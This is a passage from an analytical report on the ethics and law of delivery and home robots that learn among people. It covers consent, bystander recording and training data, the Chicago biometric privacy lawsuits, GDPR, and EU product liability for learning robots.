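A robot developer can similarly protect bystanders by training on a closed site or with virtual pedestrians. This slows the robot's learning, but nobody has to spend weeks in isolation. It is therefore arguably fairer to demand near-zero risk from a robot developer than from a vaccine researcher. On an open pavement, that demand would rule out exploration around strangers unless the robot was too slow and light to hurt them.

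Less strict standards are also possible. US research rules usually allow only minimal risk to subjects who haven't consented, while US tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries, tolerates reasonable risks. A delivery company would prefer the tort standard, because whether a risk is reasonable can depend on how useful the service is. The research standard seems more appropriate for an exploring robot, at least when it needs pedestrians in order to learn. Those pedestrians would effectively be research subjects, and it would be odd for them to lose protection because nobody had enrolled them.

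Even if ethics boards protected everyone, they would never review most company tests. A public regulator could cover all of these tests, for example through staged approval, as London and Danks have proposed for automated vehicles.

### Conditions for experiments in society

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) argues that informed consent, as used in medical ethics, transfers badly to new technology, because developers often can't identify everyone affected or disclose risks that nobody knows about yet. Van de Poel instead started from the principles behind three codes for research on people (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule) and derived 16 conditions for introducing experimental technology into society. The table groups these conditions, with suggestions for what they could mean for the robots in the poor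 district.

| Principle | Conditions from van de Poel | What the robot company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor risks while addressing privacy; be able and willing to change or stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; don't undermine resilience | Train in simulation and on a closed site, start with a few slow robots, and stop if injuries pass a set limit |
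| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; divide responsibilities clearly | Publish the expected benefits and name who can halt the test |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform subjects; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let subjects influence the experiment; let them withdraw | Tell residents, seek the council's approval, give residents a say in the rules and keep some routes free of robots |
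| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them more or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it | Keep training away from schools and care homes, offer the district an affordable service and pay for injuries |

The company's original plan is unfair even if it meets every other condition, because telling residents about the risk or monitoring it carefully doesn't give them any of the benefit.

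A company might reply that its robots are no longer experimental. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience using it to judge its benefits and risks, and some delivery robots cross roads thousands of times a day. But he also notes that experience can answer some questions about a technology while leaving others open. Nuclear power has run for over 50 years, but we have learned little from that about storing its waste for 10,000 years. Likewise, millions of crossings with one control policy are only partial evidence about the next one, and a robot that explores keeps acting in ways that are partly untested.

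Some of the conditions conflict in practice. Robot-free routes let people withdraw but may push the robots onto streets where residents have fewer choices. A developer who contains the risk very tightly will learn more slowly, which postpones any benefit.

### The appeal to future benefits

A developer can argue that robots have to learn among people to become safe, and that the injuries they later prevent will justify the ones they cause. In December 2025, Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* described two writers who compare driverless cars to drug trials in opposite ways. A neurosurgeon wrote that researchers end a trial early when a treatment works so well that continuing to give patients a placebo would be unethical, and concluded that driverless cars should spread quickly. The other writer, who co-wrote a book on driverless cars, said that a drug trial with so many deaths would have been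 halted.

Schneier found both arguments compelling, but several of his readers attacked the second. They rightly pointed out that patients die in many trials, and that what matters is whether more die with the drug than without it. The same point also limits the neurosurgeon's argument, because a trial ends early for benefit only after it has produced results. A developer still finding out whether its robot is safe can't rely on such results yet.

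The comparison also depends on what the robots replace. If the robots in the rich district replaced couriers on foot instead of couriers on mopeds, they might prevent one injury in the first year, not ten, and the training would cause more injuries than that year of service prevented. The product may also never reach the market. If only the first year of benefits is counted, the training in the original example would be expected to prevent more injuries than it causes only if the chance of a launch is above 20%.

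Even a large and certain benefit doesn't settle who should bear the risk. *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* describes the theologian Hans Jonas's worry that, if social usefulness were the only standard, the fastest way to finish risky research would be to use people who are easy to manipulate or unable to leave. A company that chose to train its robots in a district because the residents rarely complain would be following the same logic.

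The appeal to future benefits fails if the robot could have learned the same things more safely, if the risk is measured against the wrong baseline, or if the people who take the risk are excluded from the benefit. Otherwise it is a good argument, because residents who will use the robots for years have an interest in the robots learning how people on their streets behave.

### Hypothetical consent

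If developers can't ask people for consent, perhaps they can work out what people would agree to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares two well-known attempts, by John Rawls and John Harsanyi. Both imagine people choosing the rules of a society before they know their own position in it.

In Harsanyi's version, people assume that they are equally likely to be anyone. In the robot example, the training leads to eight fewer injuries overall among 220,000 residents, so they would agree to it because it reduces each person's chance of injury by 1 in 27,500. In Rawls's version, people have no idea how likely each position is, so they choose the society whose worst position is as good as possible. If living in the poor district is the worst position, they would refuse the training because it makes that position worse. Rawls was concerned with a whole social order, so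 applying his rule to a single robot test is questionable, but the two versions show that the answer can depend on what people are assumed to know about their chances of being in each position.

Hansson concludes from this kind of disagreement that people who use different rules for dealing with risk may never reach a consensus, even in imagination. If they all use the same rule, that rule determines the outcome and their consent adds nothing. According to the encyclopedia, real people are also in a very different situation from the imaginary one because they know who they are.

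Hypothetical consent is more persuasive in a narrower form. A company can reasonably assume that nearly everyone would accept a slow, padded robot that keeps well away from them and makes their street safer, but only until people object. If residents in the poor district say they don't want the robots, the company can't answer that they would have agreed if they hadn't known where they lived.

### Authorisation by elected bodies

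Steel offers a better substitute for individual consent in the form of community permission. A community can decide how everyone may drive, even though no pedestrian can forbid a particular person to drive past. In a democracy it decides this through laws and regulations, so researchers who follow them already have the community's permission. On this view, public meetings and advisory boards can improve research, but researchers don't need them to obtain consent.

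Letting public authorities decide on everyone's behalf avoids the stalemate that would result if each person had a veto, and it resembles how societies already handle traffic and building safety. However, it works only if somebody has actually made a decision. Where no law mentions robots that learn in public, a company that breaks no rules has shown only that legislators haven't prohibited its plan. Article 60 of the EU AI Act has a similar weakness because it can treat an authority's silence as approval, which residents can hardly regard as a choice made on their behalf.

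Authorisation also carries less weight where public institutions serve people badly. Steel accepts that consulting a community can make its permission more democratic, especially in such places. He thinks researchers may need to seek a community's consent separately if its institutions are thoroughly illegitimate.

Even a functioning democracy can impose risks on a minority for the majority's benefit. In the example, the poor district has about 9% of the residents, so a council could approve the training even if all the district's representatives voted against it. Van de Poel warns of this "tyranny of the majority", so his framework combines democratic approval with a fair distribution of risks and a right to withdraw.

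The engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger, whose work van de Poel discusses, suggest a more local form of approval. The developer would publish the information a rational person would need to decide, and a group representing people with similar interests and exposure to the risk would consent for them. Van de Poel asks whether the whole group would have to agree. If so, any one member could block approval, and if not, it is doubtful whether the result is still informed consent.

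A majority vote may be good enough if the group consists of people who walk the streets in question, including wheelchair users and parents of small children. The group would also need real power. US rules require researchers to consult the community before some emergency studies without individual consent, but researchers don't have to follow the community's advice. A residents' panel could have the right to suspend a robot test and to see its injury reports. The panel's approval should expire, because after a few months of learning the robots will no longer be running the policy it approved.

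## Recording bystanders and training on the recordings

A residents' panel can suspend a robot test, but the company still has the robots' recordings. These may show thousands of people who never dealt with the company, and engineers can keep training on the recordings long after the robots have left the street.

### From the camera to the trained policy

Suppose the delivery robot films the woman on the narrow pavement as it passes. *For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026) uses Dietrich's earlier distinction between sensing a person, interpreting the sensor data, and sharing the result. A robot can sense her without interpreting the data or sharing the result, so the company has several chances to keep people from seeing her.

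| Step | Who can see her | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Nobody yet | A low-resolution sensor, or a camera aimed at the ground |
| Processing on the robot | Nobody, if the robot discards the image | Keeping only her position and velocity |
| Remote viewing | The operator on duty | Blurring the live video, or showing it only when the robot needs help |
| Upload | Staff with access to the company's servers | Blurring on the robot, uploading few clips, deleting them early |
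| Labelling | Employees or contractors who mark what each image shows | Blurring first, and barring workers from keeping copies |
| Training | Usually nobody, though some models can reproduce training images | Leaving her out of the training data |
| Sharing or sale | The recipient's staff, and anyone they pass the data to | Sharing maps or statistics in place of images |

Sensors capture much less detail of a face as distance increases. A camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view puts about 144 pixels across a face 15 centimetres wide at one metre, but only 14 at ten metres. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. If its beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 1 degree apart vertically, a single sweep puts nearly 500 points on a face at one metre and about five at ten metres. The robot therefore records far more facial detail from a customer leaning over its lid than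 from someone across the street. A camera only 160 pixels wide with the same field of view would put 12 pixels across the customer's face at one metre, probably too few to recognise her.

The robot that Nagahisa and colleagues built steers by four numbers for each pedestrian, so its navigation software doesn't need a bystander's face. The software could extract those numbers and discard the image a moment later. But this works only when the robot detects her. If it misses her, there are no numbers to keep, and engineers can't find out why it missed her without the image. A developer therefore has a safety reason to store some pictures of people, especially people the robot handles badly.

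Remote operators have a similar reason to see faces. People monitor Chicago's delivery robots and can step in when something goes wrong, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. An operator deciding whether to drive past a pedestrian may want to know if the pedestrian has noticed the robot, and the direction of the pedestrian's gaze is the best clue. A company could blur the live video until an operator takes control, and not record the unblurred video.

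Companies differ in what they upload. Robot.com's *Privacy Policy* lists photos and videos of its robots' surroundings among the personal information it has collected. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, the four-legged robot Spot sends performance data, including records of falls and collisions, whenever it is online. Owners of the Enterprise version can switch this off, but owners of the Explorer version can't, and a person the robot bumps into has no say in either case.

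Sharing recordings can increase the number of people who see them. Serve Robotics advertises data from its daily routes to business partners and cities, and links its video and navigation data to "improving robot autonomy and training AI". On the same page, the company promises to ask consent for all user information, but a pedestrian isn't a user. Once a company shares her image, its deletion schedule no longer protects her unless the recipient has agreed to follow it.

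### Why blurring may not anonymise

Images are best blurred on the device, before a clear copy exists anywhere else. Bee Maps, which makes maps from dashcam images, reports that its cameras blur faces, bodies, cars and number plates before upload. It also has privacy zones where recording pauses automatically. Robot companies could do both. A robot could, for example, stop storing images when it is outside a school.

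But blurring depends on software that finds the face. Suppose the software finds 99% of faces in each frame, and the woman is in view for three seconds at ten frames a second. If its errors were independent, there would be a 26% chance that at least one of the 30 frames leaves her face unblurred. In practice, the errors will cluster, so the software may miss one person's face in every frame because it is in profile or deep shade, and find another person's every time.

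Even perfect blurring of a bystander's face may not hide her identity. Her coat, her walk and the buggy she is pushing are still visible, and these may be enough for someone who knows her to recognise her. The log also contains the time and place. If a figure in the same green coat leaves the same front door at ten past eight every weekday, the address identifies her. If the blurring is weak, someone with photographs of several suspects can also blur each one in the same way and see which matches the recording.

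IAPP's *Privacy in the age of robotics*, guidance from an association of privacy professionals, distinguishes anonymisation from de-identification. Anonymisation makes it impossible to link data back to a person, while de-identification only replaces identifying details. The guidance warns that people in images and videos may be re-identified even after the best anonymisation. Sony AI's *PPML Privacy Notice* describes blurring faces before training as pseudonymising. European law uses that term for data that someone could still connect to a person with extra information. Such data generally remains personal data, and the people in it keep their rights.

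Developers can go further and remove a bystander's whole body, or replace it with an artificial figure. This protects her better but removes more information that the developer could use. A policy that has to predict whether someone is about to step off the kerb can learn from her posture and gaze, which would be missing or invented. Training that concerns kerbs, potholes or signs would lose almost nothing, so developers have little excuse for keeping people in those images.

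### Why deletion does not undo training

During training, the software shows the neural network an example, measures the error and adjusts the network's parameters slightly:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (gradient of the error on this example)

The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. After taking the step, the software no longer needs the image, and deleting the file doesn't change the parameters. Engineers can't simply subtract the step, because the software computed every later step from parameters that already included it.

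Retraining from scratch without her recording is the sure way to remove her influence. A company that rebuilds its policy from its archive every month would do this at the next rebuild, as long as it had deleted her recording by then and replaced the old policy on every robot. If a company instead starts each version from the previous one, as most of the field-learning methods described earlier do, it would carry her influence forward indefinitely. Engineers can reduce the amount of retraining by dividing the data into, say, ten parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion means retraining only one. Quicker methods try to cancel an example's influence directly, but it is hard to check that they have succeeded.

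How much this matters to her depends on what she objects to. If she doesn't want strangers to see her, deleting the recording solves most of the problem. One clip among a million barely changes a navigation policy, and nobody can recover her picture from a network that outputs only a velocity. A model that generates video is riskier, because such models sometimes reproduce their training data. If she objects to helping the company at all, deleting the recording does very little to address her objection.

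Regulators can order a company to delete the model too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. This remedy is powerful because it takes away what the company gained, but a regulator must first find wrongdoing, so a pedestrian who changes her mind about a lawful recording can't use it.

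### The Chicago lawsuits

On 9 October 2026, two Chicago customers filed proposed class actions in Cook County against Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics. Oberoi reports in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers’ hands and face* that both men accuse the companies of violating the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. The 2008 act requires a company to give written notice and get written consent before it collects scans of a person's face or hand geometry. The notice must explain the purpose and how long the company will keep the data. The act also regulates how companies store and share the data.

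Mitchell Breidinger received a DoorDash order from a Coco robot in September 2025, and Barry Schain received three Uber Eats orders from Serve robots, most recently on 4 October. Neither had asked for a robot in the app, according to TechRadar's *Sidewalk surveillance*. They therefore became users, at the earliest, when they unlocked the lid. They allege that the robots' cameras and lidar measured their faces and hands at that point. Tech Times' *Food Delivery Robots Accused of Scanning Faces and Hands* (2026) reports that Breidinger had to stand about a metre from the sensors while he entered a code, and that he alleges a remote pilot was watching live.

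The men also allege that the companies linked images to names and addresses. Breidinger alleges that Coco shares robot data with OpenAI for AI training, and Schain alleges that Serve licenses video and lidar data to others who train their own models. Both men allege in their complaints that the robots scan the faces, hands and bodies of people they pass on pavements, although no passer-by is a named plaintiff.

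Both companies deny breaking the law. Coco's head of government relations, Carl Hansen, said "we have not collected biometric data in Chicago" and called the suit frivolous. Serve said it doesn't use the data to identify people and that its systems are "not designed to identify individuals or create biometric profiles". By late October no court had tested the claims. Tech Times notes that the complaints do not establish that anyone used the face or hand measurements to identify a person.

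Coco denies that it collected biometric data at all, while Serve mainly denies using its data to identify people. The act covers a "scan of hand or face geometry" and excludes photographs, so the dispute may depend on whether lidar points count as such a scan. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a scan must at least be capable of identifying someone. Illinois state courts don't have to follow that ruling, but if they do, the density of the points will matter. Several hundred points on a face at one metre might be enough to tell people apart, but five points at ten metres would not.

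The same ruling also helps bystanders by holding that the act protects anyone whose biometric identifiers a company holds, customer or not. The appeals court rejected a lower court's view that it was unreasonable to make Facebook get consent from strangers who appeared in its users' photos. If a pavement robot's scans count as biometric, its operator would need a signed release from everyone it scans, which is impossible on a busy street. Unlike US research rules, the Illinois act has no waiver for such cases, so the operator would have to change the sensors or discard the facial detail at once.

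Coco also says that the data it shares is navigational and leaves out the beginning and end of each trip, according to iHeartRadio's *Delivery Robots Allegedly Scan Customers And Collect Biometric Data, Lawsuits Claim* (2026). This is a sensible protection for customers, who meet the robot at the end of a trip, but it doesn't protect pedestrians, who mostly meet it in the middle. Their protection depends on whether Coco removes people from the data before sharing it. Breidinger alleges that the company has not specified that it blurs or removes faces and hands in its lidar recordings.

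The plaintiffs want $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, plus legal costs and orders to comply. Under a 2024 amendment to the act, a person can recover only once for collection if a company scans them repeatedly in the same way, so Schain's three deliveries would probably count as one. For a class of 10,000, damages for collection alone would still total between $10 million and $50 million.

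Companies take the act seriously for this reason. It has led to thousands of lawsuits in about a decade, according to Capitol News Illinois. The outlet also reported on nine more, in which journalists, podcasters and voice actors accuse companies including Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft of using their voices to train AI. Lawsuits over robots would extend the argument from voices recorded for an audience to bodies measured incidentally by a machine.

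### Pleasanton and other places without such a law

Few Americans could bring a case like Breidinger's. Only the state attorney general can enforce Texas's biometric law, and many states have neither a biometric law nor a general privacy law. California's consumer privacy law lets residents ask a business to delete their data or stop selling it. But it doesn't require a business to get consent before filming adults in the street, and it doesn't apply to city governments.

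In 2026, the Californian city of Pleasanton sent out robots to check whether its pavements are accessible to disabled people. It hired the inspection company Bureau Veritas and the robot maker Daxbot. The city's *Sidewalk Accessibility Assessment with Daxbots* describes a survey of about 360 miles of pavements and trails, 1,850 kerb ramps, 125 junctions with signals and 266 transit stops. The city says the robots collect data only on pedestrian infrastructure and "do not store personal information".

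Some residents wanted more than that assurance. Trujano (2026), in *Group of Pleasanton residents seek stronger data privacy restrictions*, reports that a growing number called for privacy guardrails after one resident found that there were essentially none. They petitioned the city to keep personal information and other data from going to companies. The city's assurance and the resident's finding can both be true. A robot may store nothing personal now even though no rule stops its operator from changing that later, and a robot that stores nothing may still transmit video.

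The survey's purpose is unusually good for bystanders, since wheelchair users stand to gain from better kerb ramps. It also needs no pictures of people. The city could therefore easily have given the residents most of what they wanted through a contract that required the companies to remove people from images before upload and delete the originals by a set date, and barred them from training other products on the images. An outside auditor could check a sample. What a robot does on the road is a separate issue, but *Robot traverses sidewalks, streets in Pleasanton to assess accessibility, safety* (Trujano, 2026) reported in September that a Daxbot crossed Main Street against a red light, which won't have helped to build trust.

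People may also misunderstand what such robots are for. When the Californian city of Hollister used Daxbots for a similar survey, the local news site BenitoLink published *Did the city of Hollister deploy law enforcement robots in May 2026* to answer that question. They were not police robots, but a resident can't tell by looking at a camera whether it is being used to measure a kerb or to watch her, so only a binding limit on the data can separate the two uses.

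### European data protection law

In the European Union, by contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any image from which someone could identify a person, even if the company recording it never learns the person's name. The company needs a legal basis for using such an image. The UK has very similar rules, which would also protect a pedestrian in Milton Keynes.

Since consent is impractical on a pavement, an operator will usually rely on *legitimate interests*. It must pass a test with three parts:

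- the interest must be lawful and real, such as avoiding collisions;
- the processing must be necessary, so that no less intrusive method would work about as well;
- the person's interests and rights must not override the operator's.

Using a camera to avoid hitting someone should be easy to justify if the robot discards the images within seconds. Keeping every image for training is much harder to justify. Suppose a robot works for ten hours a day and has 20 failures or near misses. Storing ten seconds around each would give engineers the most useful footage, and would keep only 200 of the day's 36,000 seconds, or about 0.6%. A company that also keeps the other 99.4% has to explain why it needs that footage. It also matters what people would reasonably expect, and someone stepping round a delivery robot probably doesn't expect to become training data. Children's interests carry extra weight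 in the balance of interests.

Biometric data gets stricter protection when a company uses it to identify someone uniquely, and companies usually make this lawful by getting explicit consent. An ordinary picture of a face doesn't get this stricter protection. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says that a picture of someone in a wheelchair doesn't automatically count as health data, but that it does if the company uses it to infer something about the person's health.

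The European Data Protection Board addressed AI training in an opinion of December 2024. It accepted that legitimate interests can justify training on personal data, but only case by case and after the full test. It also rejected the assumption that a trained model is always anonymous. A developer who claims anonymity must show that the chance of extracting personal data from the model is insignificant, which would be easier for a navigation policy than for a video generator. If a model was trained unlawfully and still contains personal data, later use of it can also be unlawful. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to name legitimate interests as a possible legal basis for AI, with an unconditional right to object.

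Operators must also tell people about the recording. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm collected data directly from passengers. A company that collects data this way must inform people at the time. The exemption for cases where informing everyone would take disproportionate effort is available only when the data comes from another source. The court allowed notice in layers, with the essentials on a sign and the rest somewhere easy to reach. A robot's camera seems closely comparable, so its operator would need at least a readable sign and a link, though a sign on a moving robot can be hard to read.

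A pedestrian can then object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the company must stop using her data unless it shows compelling reasons that outweigh her interests. This right is hard to use, because she has to know who filmed her and help the company find her in the recording. Some companies had suggested that people could object by shaking their heads at the camera. France's regulator, the CNIL, found this inadequate in its 2022 position on cameras that analyse people in public, partly because it makes people display their objection in public. Raising a hand to a robot has the same drawback, although it is better than having no way to object on the spot.

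These rules allow for pavement robots but favour operators who process images on board, keep only the clips around failures and delete them on a schedule. The main weakness is enforcement, because a regulator has to notice a robot before checking what happens to its images, and few pedestrians will complain about a recording they don't know exists.

### Visitors, children and cleaners at home

A household robot records fewer people than a pavement robot, but it collects much more information about each of them. It may record them undressed, ill or arguing. The owner has accepted the company's terms, but other people in the home may not have.

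The best-known leak came from robots that were still in development. In December 2022 *MIT Technology Review* revealed that workers who labelled images for iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners, had posted some of them in private social media groups, including one of a woman on a toilet and one of a child lying on the floor. Test versions of the vacuum had taken the pictures in 2020, and iRobot had sent them to Scale AI, a labelling company that used workers in Venezuela. iRobot said that the households had agreed to the recording and that it had never sold these versions to consumers. Both claims may be true, but neither helps a child, because the parents or hosts gave the consent. Few people who agree to help a vacuum cleaner recognise furniture would expect a stranger abroad to see them in the bathroom.

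Humanoids increase the risk to bystanders because some of them need human help to do chores. When 1X began taking orders for its home humanoid NEO in October 2025, it planned for remote employees to guide the robot through tasks it hadn't yet learned, and to use the data for training. Owners would choose when an operator could connect, mark rooms as off limits and have the software blur people in the operator's view. These controls are useful, but they all belong to the owner, so a guest would depend on the host to remember them. Robot help is also becoming available by the hour. Song (2026), in *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, reports on a service that costs $30 an hour, so a flatmate could come home to a robot that someone else hired for the afternoon.

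A human cleaner is in a weaker position than a guest because she may lose her job if she refuses to work in front of the robot, which could be learning to replace her. HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, a summary of research on people's concerns about robots, describes similar worries in shared institutions. In long-term care homes, a robot may let someone view common rooms remotely, and it isn't clear that the residents have really agreed. In schools, a robot working with a small group may record children who aren't part of it.

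European data protection law exempts "purely personal or household" activity, but the exemption doesn't cover a home security camera that also films a public space. The Court of Justice ruled this in 2014 in the case of František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner who put up a camera after attacks on his house. The camera filmed his own entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, and the footage led police to two suspects. His wish to protect his family and property could still count as a legitimate interest. By the same reasoning, if a home robot films while following its owner down the street, or films neighbours through a window, the owner is subject to data protection law.

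The owner may well be exempt from data protection law inside the home, but the manufacturer isn't covered by that exemption. If the company receives the video and trains on it, it needs its own legal basis for each person who appears, and the owner's acceptance of the terms doesn't provide one. In most of the United States, a guest has much less legal protection, though sound recordings can be an exception. California, for example, generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording, so a robot's live microphone may create a legal problem that its camera doesn't.

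The most useful protection would be a robot that stops uploading when it sees someone who hasn't agreed, although it has to process faces to do this. The tutoring robot that Nilgar and colleagues used took 50 samples of the participant's face and pose to tell her apart from a visitor. It then swept its head from side to side and needed three consecutive frames to confirm that somebody else was there. A home robot that worked this way would film a visitor for at least a moment, and might not notice one who came in behind it. Processing faces is still a reasonable trade for this protection if the samples stay on the robot and are cleared afterwards, as they were in that study.

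A robot's apparent privacy protections can also differ from its actual ones. In the experiment, 40 adults received mocking feedback on their Japanese while another person sat nearby. Participants rated the robot as more aware of privacy when it turned away from the visitor and showed the feedback silently on its screen than when it spoke aloud. This kept the visitor from learning something about the participant, but it didn't limit what the robot's camera could see. A guest who sees a robot turn its head might wrongly conclude that it has stopped recording. A shutter that covers the lens would be easier to trust.

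### Whether the public has a claim on the data

Companies that gain from recording the public may owe it something in return, as Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) argue for automated vehicles in *Mutual Benefit*. They want companies that test on public roads to share data through a trusted body, with the most detail on crashes, near-crashes and moments when the automation hands over control.

One argument about road tests applies the principles of the Belmont Report, a founding document of US research ethics. Respect for persons normally requires consent. When emergency researchers can't get it from unconscious patients, they consult the community and publish their results. Public authorities could similarly approve road tests on the public's behalf, but their approval means little unless they know what happens in the tests. Beneficence requires researchers to keep risk low, and a company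 that doesn't tell its rivals about a dangerous junction leaves them to discover the danger in their own tests. Justice requires a fair division of risks and benefits, but in a road test the public bears the risk now and the company collects most of the benefit.

Suppose a blind corner causes near misses between pavement robots and pedestrians, and each of four rival companies needs five near misses before it notices the pattern and slows its robots there. Working separately, the companies would cause 20 near misses. If they shared reports, five might be enough. Fifteen fewer pedestrians would be frightened or hurt, and no company would have to reveal how its software works.

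The argument from justice is less complete. Better data helps regulators, researchers and competitors, and eventually people in general, but the person the robot knocked over gets no specific benefit. Goedicke and colleagues themselves call data sharing an imperfect proxy for consent. A community can learn from shared data what it has agreed to, but someone must still have the power to refuse.

A company could object that it will collect less data if rivals can profit from what it paid to collect. This isn't very persuasive for safety reports, because, as Goedicke and colleagues point out, the US Food and Drug Administration already requires makers of medical devices to report deaths, injuries and serious malfunctions, and publishes the reports. The objection is stronger against giving away whole driving logs, which are expensive to gather and are a large part of what a robot company competes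 on.

Privacy is a better reason for holding the logs back. The public as a group may have a claim to the data, but each person in the video has an interest in fewer people seeing it. If a company had to publish its street recordings, anyone could see the woman on the pavement, not just the company's staff. Sharing the recordings through a trusted body reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, since the images can leak from each additional holder.

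The claim also weakens when the robot only records, because Goedicke and colleagues base it on the risk that tests impose, and recording by itself adds no physical risk. A tourist who photographs a street doesn't owe the people in the picture a share of anything. A fleet that films the same streets all day operates on a larger scale and uses a space that residents pay to maintain, but these differences support a claim by the city more than one by each passer-by.

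Data without people in it avoids most of these conflicts. Serve Robotics says its robots will be able to help cities report cracked pavements, fallen utility poles and accessibility problems. If the company charged for this, a city would be paying for facts about its own pavements. Free access would be a modest request in return for letting the robots use those pavements, and it would expose nobody. Counts of collisions, near misses and blocked kerb ramps are similarly safe to publish if they leave out exact times and anything that could identify the people involved. The body that receives the counts would have to define a near miss, because otherwise a company that counts only contacts would look safer than one that reports every time its robot came within half a metre of someone.

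## Damage, obstruction and permission to use public space

A robot that records nobody can still knock over a parked bicycle, drive across a front garden or block a ramp that a wheelchair user needs. The bicycle's owner can claim the cost of repair if she can show that someone is liable. The garden's owner can object to the robot's entry even if it does no damage. The wheelchair user may have lost the most, but she usually has the weakest legal claim, because the robot hasn't damaged her property and she doesn't own the pavement.

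### Negligence when the robot has changed

Many claims for damage rest on *negligence*. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that he failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her loss. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand expressed the second step as an inequality. Someone is careless if he leaves out a precaution when

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. A company could, for example, make its home robot move slowly whenever visitors are present, at a cost of 10 cents an evening in lost practice. If this would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a €450 breakage, it would save 45 cents an evening on average, and the company is careless not to do it. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the saving is only 4.5 cents, so the company has done nothing wrong and the visitor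 bears the loss. Courts rarely do this calculation, but it shows why a fault rule leaves some victims uncompensated even when everyone agrees on the facts.

Learning makes fault harder to prove. By the time a robot breaks something, it may behave quite differently from when it left the factory, and no engineer chose the movement that did the damage. If the software has since overwritten the policy that was in control, nobody can test it. The company can also argue that it designed the robot carefully and that the damage resulted from what the robot learned in the owner's home. In *Responsible Service Robots*, van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues (2025) warn that victims may miss out on adequate compensation because proving responsibility is too difficult or too expensive. One expert's report could easily cost more than a €450 loss.

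### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability is a form of *strict liability*, which means a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) replaces the strict liability rules the EU has had since 1985. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). The 1985 rules continue to apply to robots that went on the market before that date.

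Some countries will be late in passing laws to implement the directive. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. Until a country passes its law, people there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, which had long been disputed. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

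A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Under the new rules, it loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, including updates. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can send updates, so a company that retrains its robots and sends them new policies can't use this defence when a defect comes from what they learned after sale.

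Learning can also extend the right to compensation, which normally ends ten years after a product goes on the market. If continued learning substantially modifies a robot, it counts as a new product from that moment under the directive's preamble, and another ten years begin. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it both changes or increases the hazard and changes the robot's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment. A company that predicted in writing that its robot would learn to move faster might therefore keep the original deadline, although it would remain liable for defects until then.

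The injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but she gets considerable help:

- Once her claim is plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
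- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

The company can rebut each presumption. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the robot was in its control. Developers of learning robots will probably use this defence, since it is hard to predict what a robot will learn. The defence seems weak where the company retrains the policy itself, because it could have tested the new version before release, but it is stronger where the policy changes on board the robot from one movement to the next. Member states can remove the defence for particular types of product.

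### A visitor's broken camera

A man buys a home robot in Germany in January 2027. It practises clearing the table every evening, and the manufacturer sends it a retrained policy each week. In March a friend comes to dinner and puts her camera, worth €450, on the table. The robot tries a fast arm sweep it has recently learned and knocks the camera to the floor, where it breaks.

Under fault-based liability, she can claim from her host if he was careless, for instance by ignoring an instruction to pause practice when visitors come. If the instructions didn't mention visitors, he probably wasn't careless. She would then have to show that the manufacturer was careless in releasing the new policy, and the evidence is in the manufacturer's own test records. If nobody was careless, she pays for the camera herself.

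Under the new directive, she can claim compensation from the manufacturer even though she bought nothing from it and never accepted its terms. She would argue that people expect a table-clearing robot not to throw visitors' belongings on the floor. The manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that the sweeping motion developed after the sale, because its own update caused the motion. It can't rely on a warning in the manual either, since a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. If she had balanced the camera on the robot's tray, the court could reduce her compensation because she was partly to blame.

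| What went wrong | Who pays if liability depends on fault | Who pays under the new directive |
|---|---|---|
| The host ignored an instruction to pause practice | The host | The manufacturer, in full, if the robot was also defective |
| The manufacturer released a policy it had hardly tested | The manufacturer, if the visitor can prove this | The manufacturer, if the robot was defective |
| Nobody was careless, but the robot was less safe than people may expect | The visitor | The manufacturer |
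| The host installed another supplier's defective software without the manufacturer's agreement | The host or the supplier, if careless | The supplier, unless it offered free, open-source software non-commercially |

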